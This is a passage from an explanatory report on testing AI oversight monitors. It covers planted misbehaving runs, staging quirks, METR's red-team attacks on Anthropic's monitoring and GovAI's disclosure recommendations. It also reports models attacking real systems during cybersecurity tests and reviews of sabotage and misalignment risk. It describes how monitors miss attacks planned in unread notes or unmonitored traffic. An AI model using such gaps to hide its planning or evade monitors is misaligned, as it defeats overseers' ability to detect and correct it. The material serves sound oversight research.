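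Mahoney and Chan (2003) later found another flaw in the 1999 data. Each network packet carries a counter that limits how many machines can pass it on, and some values of that counter appeared only in attacks. A detector could have scored well by flagging those values, which were a quirk of the test network, without being able to recognize attacks in any other way.

Planting runs in live traffic avoids McHugh's first objection, because the harmless runs are real. The objection to the attacks still applies, and the planted runs may still have quirks that give them away. The tester might always work in the early afternoon, for example, or give all the invented customers names like "Test User". An AI monitor could flag a run because it looks staged, and the company would then overestimate the monitor's ability to catch real misbehavior.

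A company can stage harmless runs in exactly the same way as the harmful ones, with the same fake database and tester. If the monitor flags these more often than ordinary harmless runs, it is probably reacting to the staging. An occasional false alarm should count only slightly against the monitor, but if the difference in flag rates is large, the company should redo the test.

Test results also depend on who designs the attacks. In February and March 2026, METR's tester spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. The older version of the prompt-and-reply monitor largely resisted five of ten attack strategies that took moderate effort. The newer version, which reasons before it answers, scored 7.5 out of 10. Some of that improvement may be because the tester had refined the attacks mostly against the older version. When AI models designed the attacks, both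 versions scored 14 out of 15.

The tester's best strategy nearly always worked, but according to METR (2026), the monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately if they had been able to read the private notes in which the tester planned the attacks. An AI agent does much of its planning in its reasoning, which Anthropic's monitors do read. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

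This is a fair point in Anthropic's favor, but it doesn't apply to most of its customers. Their logs don't contain the model's full reasoning, so their monitors are much like one that couldn't see the tester's notes. For them, a human attacker with private notes may be quite a realistic test.

Past incidents also make good test cases because they are realistic. After Anthropic found that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, including those of the four incidents it already knew about. Anthropic reports that the scan found all four. However, an organization can only test with incidents it has discovered, and those are probably easier to find than the ones it missed.

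### What GovAI wants companies to publish

Outsiders can't run these tests on an AI company's systems, so they depend on what the company reports. In 2026 GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's and OpenAI's offline monitoring from the published information. It made five recommendations, which Anthropic's April assessment meets only in part:

| GovAI's recommendation | What Anthropic's April assessment provides |
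| --- | --- |
| Report the share of model output monitored in each type of use | Sampling rates for several kinds of traffic |
| Report the share of staged attacks that reach human review | Four of five, for the later stages of one monitor's pipeline |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure |
| Make staged attacks resemble plausible real ones | A description of where the test runs came from |

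The first three shares provide most of the information needed to work out the chain. Without the third, a company could report that nine in ten attacks reached a person and leave out that the person dismissed half of them. The fifth recommendation determines how useful the others are, and it is the hardest to meet because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks for comparison.

OpenAI's own evidence covers only misconduct that employees reported. The company could fill that gap by planting runs in which the agent misbehaves but the user sees nothing to report.

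Companies have one good reason to publish less than GovAI wants. An attacker could use a detailed account of which traffic goes unmonitored to avoid detection, and the account could end up in the training data of future models. Anthropic keeps its most serious known weaknesses out of the public version for that reason. The objection is weaker for the other figures, because an attacker learns very little from knowing that reviewers escalated 21 of 26 staged attacks or that the median delay was four hours.

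A company can also show the sensitive details to an outside reviewer who then publishes a judgment, as Anthropic has done with METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk but doubted the evidence for them. In early 2026, it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem that existed.

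METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The same reasoning applies to random review, where a couple of misses found another way suggest many that nobody has found. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, so its confidence did not come only from Anthropic's tests.

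The October 2026 review, which covered the discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August report, was more critical. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

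The doubt about detecting a higher risk is the most serious of these criticisms. A method that would give a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence either way. The August rating gives this doubt some support. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of what its model had done in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating anyway, but it did so in response to outside tests.

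METR described its October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. Anthropic has responded to criticism of its monitoring by patching some of the weaknesses that METR's tester found and, in August, extending offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. Neither step shows how sensitive the monitoring is, which would take something like a large planted-run test with published results.

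METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that AI could speed up research to a catastrophic degree. These claims don't depend much on logs, but the reviews show how much access matters. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

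Anthropic had the right to redact unpublished information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. A company that hires outsiders to test its monitoring can put the same terms in the contract, so that its board or customers at least know when information has been withheld.
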